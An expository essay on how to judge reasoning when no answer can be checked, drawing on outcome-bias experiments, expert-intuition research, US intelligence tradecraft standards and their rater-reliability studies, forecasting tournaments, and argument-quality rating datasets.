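# How to judge reasoning when there is no answer to check it against

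## Why reasoning is hard to judge when the answer cannot be checked

Judging reasoning without ground truth means telling good arguments from bad ones when nobody can look up, test or prove the answer. Ground truth is an answer, established independently of the reasoning, that a judge can check the reasoning against. Philosophers mostly work without it. So do referees who rate research proposals before anyone has tried them, supervisors who grade intelligence reports, and developers who need a way to score how well AI models reason about ethics or strategy.

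Utilitarianism is the moral theory on which the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall. In a familiar objection, a doctor has five patients who will die without transplants, and the organs of a healthy man, Chuck, would save all five. Killing Chuck seems to produce more well-being than sparing him, so the theory seems to imply that the doctor should kill him, but most people feel sure that the doctor must not. *The Rights Objection*, a chapter of an online textbook on utilitarianism, lists four replies. The first is to deny that the theory has this implication. The other three appear in general form in a companion chapter, *Objections to Utilitarianism*. A utilitarian can discount the intuition by tracing it to an unreliable process, argue that rival theories have consequences just as hard to accept, or agree that the doctor should kill Chuck. Critics have answers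 to all four. Philosophers who know all these arguments still disagree about which side is right, and they have no procedure for settling the question that both sides would accept.

A mathematics problem comes with a procedure for checking the answer. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 that bears on how the prime numbers are spaced. The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so it could be verified without anyone finding the argument persuasive or even understanding it. The next day, the maintainers of Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct in the Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of volunteers had compiled the code and obtained the same file. Two separate tools had confirmed that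 the theorem proved was the Riemann hypothesis as Mathlib states it, and several checking programs, written by different people in different programming languages, had accepted the proof. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) logs 175,187 modules with no rejections.

Checking a proof in Lean still takes some judgement. A user can redefine basic notions and then prove something that only looks like a famous theorem. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* explains that an expert therefore has to confirm that the formal statement matches the mathematical claim. But this is one narrow question about meaning, and specialists had settled it for the Riemann hypothesis before the proof arrived.

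*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) calls a question conceptual if it has no realistically accessible ground truth and no widely accepted method for resolving it, but people can still make progress on it by weighing arguments. The paper gives the Riemann hypothesis as one example of a question that is not conceptual. Mathematicians had not resolved it by 2025, but they agreed on what would count as an answer. Many practical questions are a mixture. When people choose a voting rule, for example, a proof can settle whether a given set of requirements is self-contradictory, but which requirements the rule ought to meet is a conceptual question.

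*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper on automating AI safety work, separates crisp tasks from fuzzy ones. On crisp tasks, people can verify success and experts reliably agree on the answer. Fuzzy tasks lack clear criteria, and reasonable experts may differ on them. Fuzziness alone causes little trouble. Hardly anyone could write down the rule for deciding whether a photograph contains a bus, yet people decide it easily. Bowkis and colleagues call fuzzy tasks hard to supervise when human judgement on them is systematically flawed. It is difficult to establish whether the dispute over Chuck is one of these, because the plainest way to show that people's judgements are systematically wrong is to compare them with the right answers.

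### Conclusions, arguments and contributions

Measuring the quality of reasoning on such a question requires a proxy, usually ratings or votes, that can be measured in place of the quality itself. A proxy can be mistaken for an answer key. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports on the second of two surveys of what professional philosophers believe; the first, in 2009, covered 931 philosophers and 30 questions. Such a survey shows how opinion divides within a profession, but it would take a further argument to show that the more popular view is right.

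It also matters whether the judge is rating a conclusion, an argument or a contribution. A conclusion is a claim such as "utilitarianism is false". An argument is the reasoning offered for that claim, such as the one that uses Chuck. A contribution is what a piece of work adds to a field or discussion. A conclusion can be false even when the argument for it is good, and a bad argument can reach a true conclusion by accident. A paper that restates the transplant case flawlessly contributes almost nothing, because moral philosophers already know the case, but a paper whose main argument fails may contribute a great deal if the failure exposes an assumption nobody had noticed. Cooper and colleagues hold that arguments are easier to judge than conclusions, which is clearly true in some cases. For example, an objection about infinite amounts of well-being has almost no force against someone who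 defends utilitarianism only for finite cases, and a reader can see this without knowing whether utilitarianism is true.

### Good decisions with bad outcomes

Outcomes are poor evidence about the reasoning behind a single decision, even in fields like medicine and investing, where events eventually show whether the patient recovered or the investment paid off. A sensible bet can lose, yet people give outcomes far too much weight.

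*Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) is the classic demonstration that a decision's outcome affects how people judge the thinking behind it. In the first of its five experiments, 20 students read fifteen descriptions of medical decisions and rated the quality of the thinking from 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite decision inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one case, a physician decided to perform a bypass operation on a 55-year-old man with chest pain. The operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across seven matched pairs of cases, the average gap was 0.70 points. This probably understates the effect, because each student saw both versions of every case and many remembered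 their earlier rating and repeated it.

The students might have inferred from the death that the physician had missed a warning sign. Baron and Hershey grant that if a judge does not know what the decision-maker knew, a bad result is fair evidence of a bad decision, which is why accidents lead to inquiries. In their third experiment, they therefore used gambles on a fair roulette wheel and told participants that the gambler had no information that they lacked. On a scale from 30 to −30, a man who gave up a certain $200 for an 80% chance of $300 scored 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. The gamble's result affected scores even when the man declined it. A man who took the certain $200 scored 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

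The last experiment is the most striking because, in one version, the unlucky person reasoned better than the lucky one. Students in a class of 111 imagined a classmate drawing cards for them both, with each red card winning them $20 apiece. One deck was half red, and the proportion of red cards in the other, a mystery deck, was unknown. The classmate drew first from the mystery deck and then switched to the half-red one. Switching makes sense after a black card, which is some evidence that the mystery deck has fewer red cards than black, but staying makes more sense after a red card. Yet among students who read that the classmate had won both times, 13 became more willing to let the classmate choose for them again and 1 became less willing. Among those who read that the classmate had lost both times, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

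The reason for this is only partly clear. In their second experiment, Baron and Hershey tested whether an outcome draws attention to the considerations that fit it, so that a death on the operating table makes the risk of death seem more important. They found this pattern when a physician chose surgery but not when the patient did.

In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the bypass experiment with a larger sample of 692 people, each of whom saw only one version of the case. The average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. The gap was 0.77 standard deviations when the patient had made the decision and 1.10 when the physician had. These gaps are larger than in the original, but the comparison is rough because the design changed. Seven of the eight students whom Baron and Hershey questioned after their first experiment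 said that outcomes should not count, whereas most people in the replication thought that they should. Those people seem to have been applying a mistaken principle rather than making a slip. But the 44 who said outcomes should not count also gave higher ratings after a success (1.71) than after a failure (0.96).

Someone who judges arguments about utilitarianism never learns an outcome. However, a firm opinion about the answer could have the same effect as knowing an outcome, leading the judge to rate reasoning as good whenever it reaches the conclusion they favor. These experiments did not test that, but they give reason to doubt that a judge who sincerely intends to rate only the reasoning will succeed.

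### When expert intuition deserves trust

Whether it helps to have experts judge the reasoning depends on how they acquired their expertise. Daniel Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of intuition, while Gary Klein had studied firefighters and nurses whose snap judgements were remarkably good. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the two psychologists, though from opposed schools, agree that skilled intuition needs two things. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, which are signs with a stable relation to what happens next. The expert must also have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback.

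Experienced fire commanders meet both conditions because buildings about to collapse give signs, and the commander soon learns whether they collapsed. Stock pickers fail the first condition because a share's price already reflects the public information that would predict its future. Long-range political forecasters also fail it. Kahneman and Klein cite fifteen years of research by Philip Tetlock, which found that these experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers.

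For conceptual questions, the first condition is hard to assess, though there may be features of an argument that go along with its being right. The second condition is not met, because philosophers never find out whether their verdict on the transplant case was right. The only feedback they get is the reaction of other philosophers, which can mislead them. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed to have a gift for sensing which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, and so gave them the disease. Philosophers could be making a similar mistake if they train students to share their intuitions and then take the students' agreement as confirmation.

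This need not discredit everything a philosopher does. Kahneman and Klein observe that experts are usually skilled at some of their tasks and not others. Auditors, for example, may judge accounts receivable well and signs of fraud badly. Philosophers get quick, clear correction when an inference is invalid or a word changes meaning partway through an argument. They may therefore be good at spotting such faults, yet have no comparable training in how much an intuition about Chuck should weigh against a general principle. They cannot easily feel the difference because confidence, on Kahneman and Klein's account, depends largely on how coherent the available information is, and flimsy evidence can be very coherent.

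### Two accounts of good reasoning

A disagreement about what good reasoning is underlies these practical problems. In 1979 the American philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Even faultless logic can lead from false premises to false conclusions, so Goldman refined his view to judge a way of reasoning by whether it mostly produces true conclusions when it starts from true premises.

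Reliabilism has several strengths. It gives us a reason to care about reasoning well, which is that doing so helps us get things right. It explains what is wrong with a conspiracy theorist whose beliefs fit together perfectly. It also allows for luck, because reliability concerns the long run and the patient's death is a single outcome. Its drawback is that we can't judge the quality of reasoning when we can't find out the truth. To estimate how often a style of moral argument reaches the truth, for example, we would need a set of its conclusions already sorted into true and false.

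Deduction is an exception, because logicians can prove that a valid form never leads from true premises to a false conclusion, whatever the subject. But that proof helps little with the case of Chuck. The argument is that utilitarianism requires the doctor to kill him, the doctor ought not to, and so utilitarianism is false. The inference is valid, so the dispute is entirely about the premises.

The main rival views hold that the quality of reasoning depends on features of the reasoning itself. On one view, people reason well when they respond properly to the reasons they have and give each consideration the weight it deserves. The best case for this view is a thought experiment in which a demon fabricates all of someone's experiences, and she draws from them exactly the inferences a careful scientist would draw. Nearly all her beliefs about the world are false, so her methods are unreliable,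 yet it seems wrong to call her a bad reasoner. On another view, the quality of reasoning depends on coherence. In moral philosophy this usually takes the form of reflective equilibrium, which the same textbook's *Introduction* describes as weighing the force of an intuition about a case against the plausibility of the principle it threatens, and revising whichever has the weaker support. A defender of coherence can add that nobody can set aside all their beliefs at once to compare them with the facts, and that even an experiment persuades only people who already believe something about the instruments.

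If either rival is right, a judge can assess reasoning directly by reading the text and asking whether the reply meets the objection, whether the author has left out an obvious consideration, and whether page three contradicts page one. But the judges may share an error. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, the medium through which nineteenth-century physicists widely supposed that light must travel. A panel of the best physicists of 1880 would probably have marked down an essay that did without the aether, for neglecting something they all thought was obviously important. Michelson and Morley's experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 eventually corrected the field, but there is no such experiment to correct a shared error about the weight of moral intuitions. Checking for coherence also doesn't show which view is right, because a utilitarian who calmly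 accepts the killing of Chuck and an opponent who rejects the whole theory can both be perfectly consistent.

What a score means depends on which of these views one holds. Suppose a judge uses a rubric, a written list of criteria with instructions for scoring each. A reliabilist will see the total as at best indirect evidence of good reasoning, and as useless until someone shows that high totals go with true conclusions. Someone who thinks good reasoning is responsiveness to reasons can treat the total as a direct but imperfect measurement of it, and will want to know how accurate the measurement is.

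### Agreement between judges

In psychology, measurements are judged by their reliability and validity, terms that have different meanings in philosophy. Reliability is the degree to which repeating a measurement gives the same result. Validity is the degree to which the measurement captures what it is meant to capture. A bathroom scale that always reads four kilos too high is reliable, but its readings are wrong.

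Poor reliability limits validity. In standard test theory, the correlation between a score and anything else cannot exceed the square root of the score's reliability, so a rating with a reliability of 0.49 can correlate at most 0.70 with the quality it is meant to measure. Kahneman and Klein describe a 1970 study in which Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians classify patients as psychotic or neurotic from personality-test profiles, then fitted a simple formula to each clinician's judgements. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. Each formula had no insight that its clinician lacked, but it applied the same weights every time.

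The usual evidence that human judges are reliable is inter-rater agreement, or how closely the verdicts of judges working independently match. Raw percentages of agreement overstate their reliability. Suppose two judges read the same 200 essays, and each calls 50 of them good.

| | Second judge: good | Second judge: not good |
|---|---|---|
| First judge: good | 25 | 25 |
| First judge: not good | 25 | 125 |

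They agree on 150 essays out of 200, or 75%, which sounds respectable. But two people who handed out "good" at random to a quarter of the essays would both say "good" 0.25 × 0.25 = 6.25% of the time and both say "not good" 0.75 × 0.75 = 56.25% of the time, and so would agree on 62.5% by chance. Cohen's kappa, the common measure of chance-corrected agreement, divides the agreement achieved beyond chance by the most that was possible beyond chance:

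κ = (0.75 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625) = 0.125 / 0.375 ≈ 0.33

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Here, the kappa of 0.33 is less misleading than the 75% agreement rate because, as the table shows, when the first judge calls an essay good, the second agrees only half the time. Kappa also depends on how often the judges use each verdict. If both had called half the essays good and still agreed on 75%, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa would have been 0.50.

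Calculating kappa requires no ground truth, which makes it attractive for conceptual questions, but a high kappa doesn't show that the judges are right. Two judges who always preferred the longer essay would reach a kappa close to 1. Two physicists sorting essays on light in 1880 might do the same, because both probably believed that light travels through an ether, an idea physicists later abandoned.

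### Testing a proxy where the answers are known

Researchers usually test the proxy's validity on questions with known answers. Judges rate the reasoning on each question without seeing the correct answer, and the researchers check whether higher-rated reasoning reaches that answer more often. If it does, they use the same rating method on questions without known answers.

The last step assumes that whatever tied the ratings to correctness on the first set of questions still does so on the second. Bowkis and colleagues face a version of this problem when they consider training AI systems on tasks people can supervise and relying on the skill to carry over to tasks they cannot. Someone then has to predict how the skill will generalise, because nobody can directly measure performance on the second kind of task.

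The assumption can fail in several ways. A judge who can work out the answer to a test question may rate the reasoning by whether it reaches that answer, much as Baron and Hershey's students did, but can't do this with Chuck. Expertise is specific to particular subjects, so a judge who is excellent on proofs or medical cases may be ordinary on ethics. The test questions are also unrepresentative, because questions tend to have known answers when there is a good method for answering them, and the lack of such a method is part of what makes a question conceptual.

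The assumption that people who judge reasoning well on checkable questions will also do so on uncheckable ones is more plausible for some faults than for others. Contradictions are faults in both engineering and ethics, so a judge who reliably catches them in one can probably catch them in the other. There is no comparable reason to trust a judge's sense of how much weight an intuition deserves. A closer test would have judges rate old arguments about questions that looked hopeless at the time but were later settled by evidence, without telling the judges how they were settled. This test would still cover only questions that turned out to have a method for answering them.

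## Intelligence reports graded on how they were reasoned

American intelligence agencies grade reports on how the analysts reasoned, because supervisors have to decide whether a report is good enough before they can know whether its conclusions are correct. For example, a report might assess whether a foreign government is hiding a weapons programme. The truth may come out eventually, but officials usually have to act on the report before then.

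US intelligence agencies adopted written standards for reasoning after two failures. They did not foresee the attacks of 11 September 2001, and in a joint assessment in October 2002 they wrongly concluded that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Congress responded with the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004, which created the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) to oversee the agencies and made it responsible for checking their reports against standards of "analytic tradecraft". ODNI issued the standards in 2007 as Intelligence Community Directive 203 and revised them in 2015 and 2023.

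Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman (2018), in *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, review the critics of this reform, many of whom think policy-makers were more to blame than analysts. Better-written reports do little good if the people who read them have already decided what to do. One of the paper's examples is an informant code-named Curve Ball, the main source for the claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons plants. The only American intelligence official who had met him warned the CIA that he might not be credible. A CIA official replied that "this war's going to happen regardless" of what Curve Ball had said.

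### The nine standards

The 2015 version of the directive, ODNI's *Analytic Standards*, requires reports to be objective, independent of politics, timely and based on all available sources. They must also meet nine tradecraft standards, under which analysts should:

1. Describe the quality and credibility of their sources, data and methods, including how old the information is and whether someone may be trying to deceive them.
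2. Express uncertainty in a fixed vocabulary and explain where it comes from. "Unlikely" means a probability of 20–45%, "likely" means 55–80%, and "almost certain" means 95–99%.
3. Separate the underlying information from their own assumptions and judgements, and explain what follows if an assumption is wrong.
4. Assess plausible alternative explanations, especially when uncertainty is high or an improbable event would matter a great deal.
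5. Address the concerns of the officials who will use the report, and spell out the implications.
6. Argue clearly and logically, with the main message first and any significant contrary information acknowledged.
7. Explain how their judgements differ from those in earlier reports, or confirm that they are the same.
8. Make the most accurate judgements that the available information allows, without avoiding hard ones for fear of being wrong.
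9. Use charts, tables or images where these make the analysis clearer.

Nobody can grade a report for accuracy when it is written. According to the directive, clear wording lets people assess accuracy later, "when all necessary information is available". ODNI's graders use an unpublished 26-page rubric called the Rating Scale, which van Gelder (2019) describes in a detailed critique. For eight of the standards, the grades are poor (0), fair (1), good (2) and excellent (3). For accuracy, they are "unclear", "conditioned" and "unconditioned", which seem to describe how the analyst stated a judgement. A clearly stated judgement can therefore get the best grade and still turn out to be false.

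Some critics find the standards too elementary to improve anyone's work. According to the National Intelligence University (2024), defenders and many critics agree that the standards have raised the minimum quality of reports, though not necessarily the quality of the best ones.

### How closely judges agree

Marcoci and colleagues argue that the directive can improve analysis only if three assumptions hold. Different people must apply the standards consistently, the standards must capture good reasoning, and good reasoning must lead to accurate judgements. The researchers tested the first two assumptions in two experiments.

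In the first, 41 postgraduate students in London graded 27 reports on invented intelligence problems after half an hour with a simplified Rating Scale. Three students graded each report. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the reports. A value of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and the students scored 0.29. Their scores also correlated only weakly (0.29) with ratings by members of the research team, who knew the problems well and served as the experts.

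In the second experiment, 36 new students practised in small groups before grading, and agreement rose to 0.61 on the ten reports that three people graded. This may overstate the benefit of training. The researchers had picked the reports on which the earlier students agreed least, so some improvement was likely by chance. The students who graded a given report had also just practised together, and may have come to interpret the rubric in a way that other groups did not. With only ten reports, the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.10 to 0.89.

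In a larger study, *Better Together* (Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues, 2019), fifteen people with experience marking essays each graded the same 64 reports over four days. The judges discussed sample reports for two hours until they agreed on how to read the criteria, then worked alone. The researchers left out the standard about earlier reports, because the invented problems had none, and added up the scores on the other eight. The reliability of a single judge's total was 0.37, which the researchers class as poor. It rose to 0.50 for the average of two judges, 0.61 for three and 0.90 for all fifteen.

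Reliability limits validity, so a single judge's total could correlate at most about 0.6 with a report's real quality, and the average of three judges' totals at most 0.78. Much of the noise came from judges disagreeing about one criterion, the use of visual information. Dropping it raised the reliability of three judges from 0.61 to 0.76, nearly as much as doubling the number of judges would have.

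### What pooling judges can and cannot fix

The benefit of adding judges can be calculated in advance. Suppose that each judge's score is the report's true score plus an error, and that the errors of different judges are independent. If the total variance of one judge's scores is 1, the reliability r is the part of it that comes from real differences between reports, and the remaining 1 − r is error. Averaging k judges leaves the first part unchanged and divides the second by k. The reliability of the average is therefore

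r / (r + (1 − r)/k) = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Under the Spearman-Brown formula, three judges who each have a reliability of 0.4 reach a combined reliability of 1.2/1.8 ≈ 0.67, and five reach 2.0/2.6 ≈ 0.77. The first two extra judges add 0.27, but the next two add only 0.10. Marcoci and colleagues measured a reliability of 0.366 for one judge, from which the formula gives 0.63 for three, close to the 0.61 they found.

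The "true score" in this calculation is only the average that an unlimited number of similar judges would give, so pooling judges' scores removes their individual errors but not a shared preference for, say, section headings.

The fifteen judges suspected that the rubric rewarded the wrong things. One complained in a discussion afterwards that it "rewarded just putting headings and separating information". Another described a report that had scored very well although it did not address the question. A third objected that an author who states a probability without explaining it gets a "fair", while one who tries to explain it and makes a mistake loses marks. Van Gelder suggests that working out what an argument assumes is hard, so a tired judge may just check that the report has a passage labelled as assumptions.

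Adding up the scores is also a problem, because a simple total gives charts as much weight as logic. A report with terrible errors of reasoning can still score well if it does everything else properly. Van Gelder reports that Mark Burgman, a researcher in both studies, suggested that judges use rules instead. For example, a report might count as excellent overall only if its logic is excellent and everything else is at least good. But someone has to choose the rules, and the choice matters. In the first experiment with the London students, agreement fell from 0.29 to zero when the researchers gave evidence and reasoning more weight than communication.

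ODNI's own procedure also involves three people. Two grade a report and can confer to reach a consensus, and a third checks the result. This differs from averaging independent scores. Van Gelder says outsiders do not know how reliable ODNI's procedure is on real intelligence reports.

### Reasoning in teams: CREATE and SWARM

The reports in these studies came from a research programme called CREATE, short for Crowdsourcing Evidence, Argumentation, Thinking and Evaluation. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the intelligence agencies, launched it in 2017 to find out whether groups working online could reason better than analysts using ordinary methods. Wright (2020) recounts the programme's history in *Intelligence analysis in multidisciplinary teams*. IARPA planned three phases over four and a half years and began by funding four projects.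 It chose one, the University of Melbourne's SWARM, for the second phase and ended the programme before the third.

A team on the SWARM platform saw the problem, a drafting space and a chat window on one screen. Members worked under animal pseudonyms such as "quokka46" so that they could criticise one another freely. Each wrote an answer with the reasoning behind it, commented on the others' answers and rated them from 0 to 100. The answer with the highest average rating became the first draft of the team's report. The platform offered a set of analytic techniques but did not require anyone to use them. Working on another platform for intelligence analysis, Stromer-Galley, Rossini and colleagues (2018) likewise found that a light structure was more effective than a rigid one.

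The SWARM researchers scored the "quality of reasoning" in finished reports mainly by adding up grades on the Rating Scale. They also tried pairwise comparisons, in which a judge reads two answers to the same problem and picks the one with the better justification. *Validating a forced-choice method for eliciting quality-of-reasoning judgments* (Marcoci, Webb and colleagues, 2023) used problems with known answers to check whether the reasoning judges preferred had led to better answers.

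The researchers assigned 233 volunteers to teams of 5 to 21 people and gave them 48 hours to solve a set of problems, including logic questions, probability puzzles and photographs to locate on a map. This produced 279 written justifications for answers to 17 problems. The judges were 218 workers from an online marketplace and, on nine of the problems, six experts who had taught logic. The researchers did not tell the judges which answers were correct. When one answer in a pair was more accurate, the marketplace workers preferred its justification 62% of the time and the experts 74%. On the problems that both groups judged, under a slightly different scoring method, the figures were 66% and 76%.

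Judges also preferred the justifications from teams of 21 to those from teams of five more than 80% of the time. Two experts judging the same pair of justifications agreed 81% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

These results are respectable, but the judges may have done well by solving the problems themselves. They scored highly where a correct answer is easy to recognise. On a visual pattern puzzle, for example, the novices preferred the more accurate side 98% of the time. They also reached 74% on a task few teams had managed, identifying the source of a document, perhaps because a correct source is easy to confirm once somebody has named it.

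The results were much worse on a problem about probability. Groups A and B have 100 members each, and 20% of group A and 60% of group B have a flying licence. A person drawn at random from the 200 has no licence. Since 80 people in group A and 40 in group B lack one, the probability that this person belongs to group A is 80/120, or 67%. One team gave this answer in a few plain lines. Another defined its symbols and worked through Bayes' theorem (the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence), but calculated the probability for someone who *has* a licence and got 25%. Only 7% of answers to this problem were correct. The novices preferred the more accurate side 52% of the time, and the experts only 44%, despite their training in logic.

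Judges who cannot work out the answer may fall back on how an argument looks. In this study, longer justifications tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.27 between length and accuracy. The share of comparisons that a justification won had a somewhat higher correlation with accuracy, at 0.34 for the novices and 0.41 for the experts. The researchers also trained a statistical model on 121 features of the text, such as its length and its use of phrases like "on the other hand". The model could not follow the arguments, but its predictions of how often new justifications would win had a correlation of more than 0.5 with the judges' choices. An analyst who knew this could improve a report's score by making it longer and adding the right phrases.

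### Whether better process means better judgement

None of this tests the directive's third assumption, that analysts who follow the standards will be right more often. Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman quote Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, psychologists who study forecasting, as saying that the agencies have "tacitly placed a massive institutional bet" on this assumption. Sherman Kent, a founder of American intelligence analysis, thought it almost impossible to say how accurate the agencies' estimates were. One difficulty is that when an event judged 70% likely doesn't happen, the judgement wasn't necessarily wrong. This mostly affects single cases, because over many judgements researchers can check whether events that analysts called 70% likely happened about 70% of the time.

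They can also test the techniques that the agencies recommend. The best known is the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, which Richards Heuer, a former CIA officer, devised to stop analysts from settling on a favourite explanation and looking only for evidence that supports it. The analyst lists the plausible hypotheses across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then marks whether each item is consistent with each hypothesis. Items that fit every hypothesis do not help to choose between them. The analyst tentatively prefers the hypothesis with the least evidence against it, then checks how much that conclusion depends on a few doubtful items.

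The method can make useful evidence look useless if the marks record only consistency. In the flying-licence problem, the lack of a licence is consistent with membership of either group, but it is twice as probable in group A.

*Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) compared analysts who had just learned the technique with others from the same cohort who had not. The trained analysts were better at judging how useful each piece of information was, but their final probabilities were slightly less accurate. By contrast, adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and then averaging them across analysts cut the average error by 61%. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) found that analysts trained in the technique did not follow all its steps. Its poor results may therefore be partly because it is hard to use, though that is also a reason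 not to rely on it.

The evidence for other such techniques is thin. Marcoci and colleagues cite Stephen Coulthart's review of twelve techniques in an official handbook. He found that researchers had studied only six of them, three credibly, and that one of those three worked consistently. A technique can also overcorrect, for example by making overconfident analysts too timid.

Reasoning written down for its own sake may be more informative. In forecasting tournaments, participants give probabilities for events such as elections and ceasefires, and the organisers score them once the outcome is known. *What Do Forecasting Rationales Reveal About Thinking Patterns of Top Geopolitical Forecasters?* (Karvetski and colleagues, 2022) used software to analyse the explanations that people wrote for their forecasts. The best forecasters more often asked how frequently similar events had happened,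 and they did more to weigh conflicting considerations. Marcoci, Webb and colleagues applied the same measure of references to past cases to the 148 justifications for the nine problems that both novices and experts had judged. This measure was among the textual features most closely related to accuracy. However, good forecasters may write this way because they think this way, in which case teaching others to imitate the wording would not improve their forecasts.

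*Accountability and Adaptive Performance Under Uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) is the most direct test of grading people on process. In a ten-month tournament, the researchers randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to answer for how they reasoned, for how accurate they were, for both, or for neither. Forecasters who answered for accuracy did better than those who answered for their reasoning, and the gap grew over time, although earlier psychologists had mostly warned against holding people to outcomes, partly because outcomes depend on luck. But those who answered for their reasoning shared knowledge more effectively, which made the people who read their explanations more accurate. Forecasters who answered for both were more accurate than those who answered only for their reasoning, and shared knowledge better than those who answered only for accuracy.

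Luck matters less in a forecasting tournament than in a single decision because each forecaster answers many questions, and the results come back within months. An analyst who writes about a country's nuclear plans for the next decade gets no such quick feedback and may have changed jobs by the time anyone knows the answer.

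## Short arguments rated by crowds and by theories of argument

Under the intelligence directive, analysts must argue logically, but graders decide what counts as logical in a given paragraph. Informal logic, the branch of philosophy that studies everyday arguments, has more detailed criteria. Computer scientists have turned these into rating scales, partly to build software that can search for strong arguments or help people write them.

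### Criteria for everyday arguments

Logical validity is too narrow a standard for most everyday arguments. *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language* (Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues, 2017) discusses a short argument against the death penalty, which says that everyone, even a murderer, has an inalienable right to life and that executing a person violates that right. The conclusion that the death penalty is wrong is unstated and does not strictly follow from these two premises. Adding the premise that violating an inalienable right is always wrong would make the argument valid. But any argument can be made valid by adding a premise, so validity alone does little to separate good arguments from bad ones.

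The philosophers Ralph Johnson and Anthony Blair proposed instead that an argument's premises should be acceptable, relevant to the conclusion and together sufficient to support it. A premise is acceptable if the audience could rationally believe it, which is easier to judge than whether it is true. The premises about the right to life are clearly relevant. Their acceptability is doubtful, because many supporters of the death penalty think that murderers forfeit this right, and the argument denies this without giving a reason. Their sufficiency is also doubtful, because people have a right to liberty too, yet most accept that the state may imprison criminals. The argument therefore needs a reason to treat life differently.

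Stephen Toulmin's *The Uses of Argument* (1958) divides an argument into parts according to the job each part does.

| Part | Job | In the death-penalty argument |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The conclusion | The state should not execute anyone (unstated) |
| Data | The information offered in support | Everyone has a right to life, and execution violates it |
| Warrant | The link from data to claim | The state should never violate an inalienable right (unstated) |
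| Backing | Support for the warrant | None; a human rights treaty might serve |
| Qualifier | How firmly the claim holds | None; "presumably" would be one |
| Rebuttal | Exceptions and counterarguments | None; "unless murderers forfeit the right" would be one |

Toulmin's scheme is good at showing what an author has left out, but a terrible argument could contain all six parts of the scheme, which does not help a reader decide whether the warrant is true. Johnson and Blair's criteria require the reader to decide that, so a reader's opinion of the death penalty can easily affect their rating of an argument about it.

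### Fifteen scales and three experts

Wachsmuth and colleagues combined these and other theories into a taxonomy with three main dimensions. Cogency covers Johnson and Blair's three criteria. Effectiveness is whether the argument persuades its audience, and reasonableness is whether it helps to resolve the issue in a way the audience can accept. These three are divided into eleven narrower dimensions, such as clarity, emotional appeal and "global sufficiency", which means answering foreseeable objections. Overall quality is the fifteenth dimension.

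In a pilot, seven of the researchers rated 20 online comments. Their agreement was at most 0.22 on any dimension, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa that can handle several judges and ordered scores. They discussed the results and rewrote the guidelines. Three experts then scored 320 texts from a debate website from 1 to 3 on every dimension. The texts covered issues such as whether to ban plastic water bottles. All three experts regarded 304 of the texts as arguments.

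| Dimension | Agreement (alpha) |
|---|---|
| Overall quality | 0.51 |
| Reasonableness | 0.50 |
| Effectiveness | 0.45 |
| Cogency | 0.44 |
| Clarity | 0.35 |
| Global sufficiency | 0.27 |
| Emotional appeal | 0.26 |

These figures overstate agreement, because each comes from the two of the three experts who agreed most on that dimension. Wachsmuth and colleagues also stress that at least two of the three gave the same score 87.5% to 98% of the time. But three people choosing at random among three scores would all differ only 2/9 of the time, so at least two would match 78% of the time. Chance matches are even more common when one score dominates. On global sufficiency, where 231 of the 304 texts got the lowest score, at least two experts matched 98% of the time even though alpha was only 0.27.

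Each expert's ratings for cogency and effectiveness were also strongly correlated, at 0.81 on average. This may be because cogent arguments really are more persuasive, or because the experts formed one general impression and let it affect every score.

### Ten votes on each argument

IBM, which had built a program to debate people, wanted far more data than three experts could provide. In *A Large-scale Dataset for Argument Quality Ranking*, Gretz, Friedman and colleagues (2019) collected 30,497 arguments on 71 controversial topics, all between 35 and 210 characters long. Ten crowd workers voted on whether, regardless of their own opinion, they would recommend that a friend use each argument unchanged in a speech on that side of the topic. They also marked which side the argument supported.

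To catch careless workers, the researchers planted test questions about which side an argument was on. They discarded all answers from workers who failed more than 20% of these questions, usually 5% to 10% of workers. They also recruited only from a group of 600 who had agreed well with others in earlier tasks. These precautions ensured that workers read the arguments, but not that they judged them well. Average agreement (kappa) between workers was 0.83 on which side an argument supported and 0.12 on its quality.

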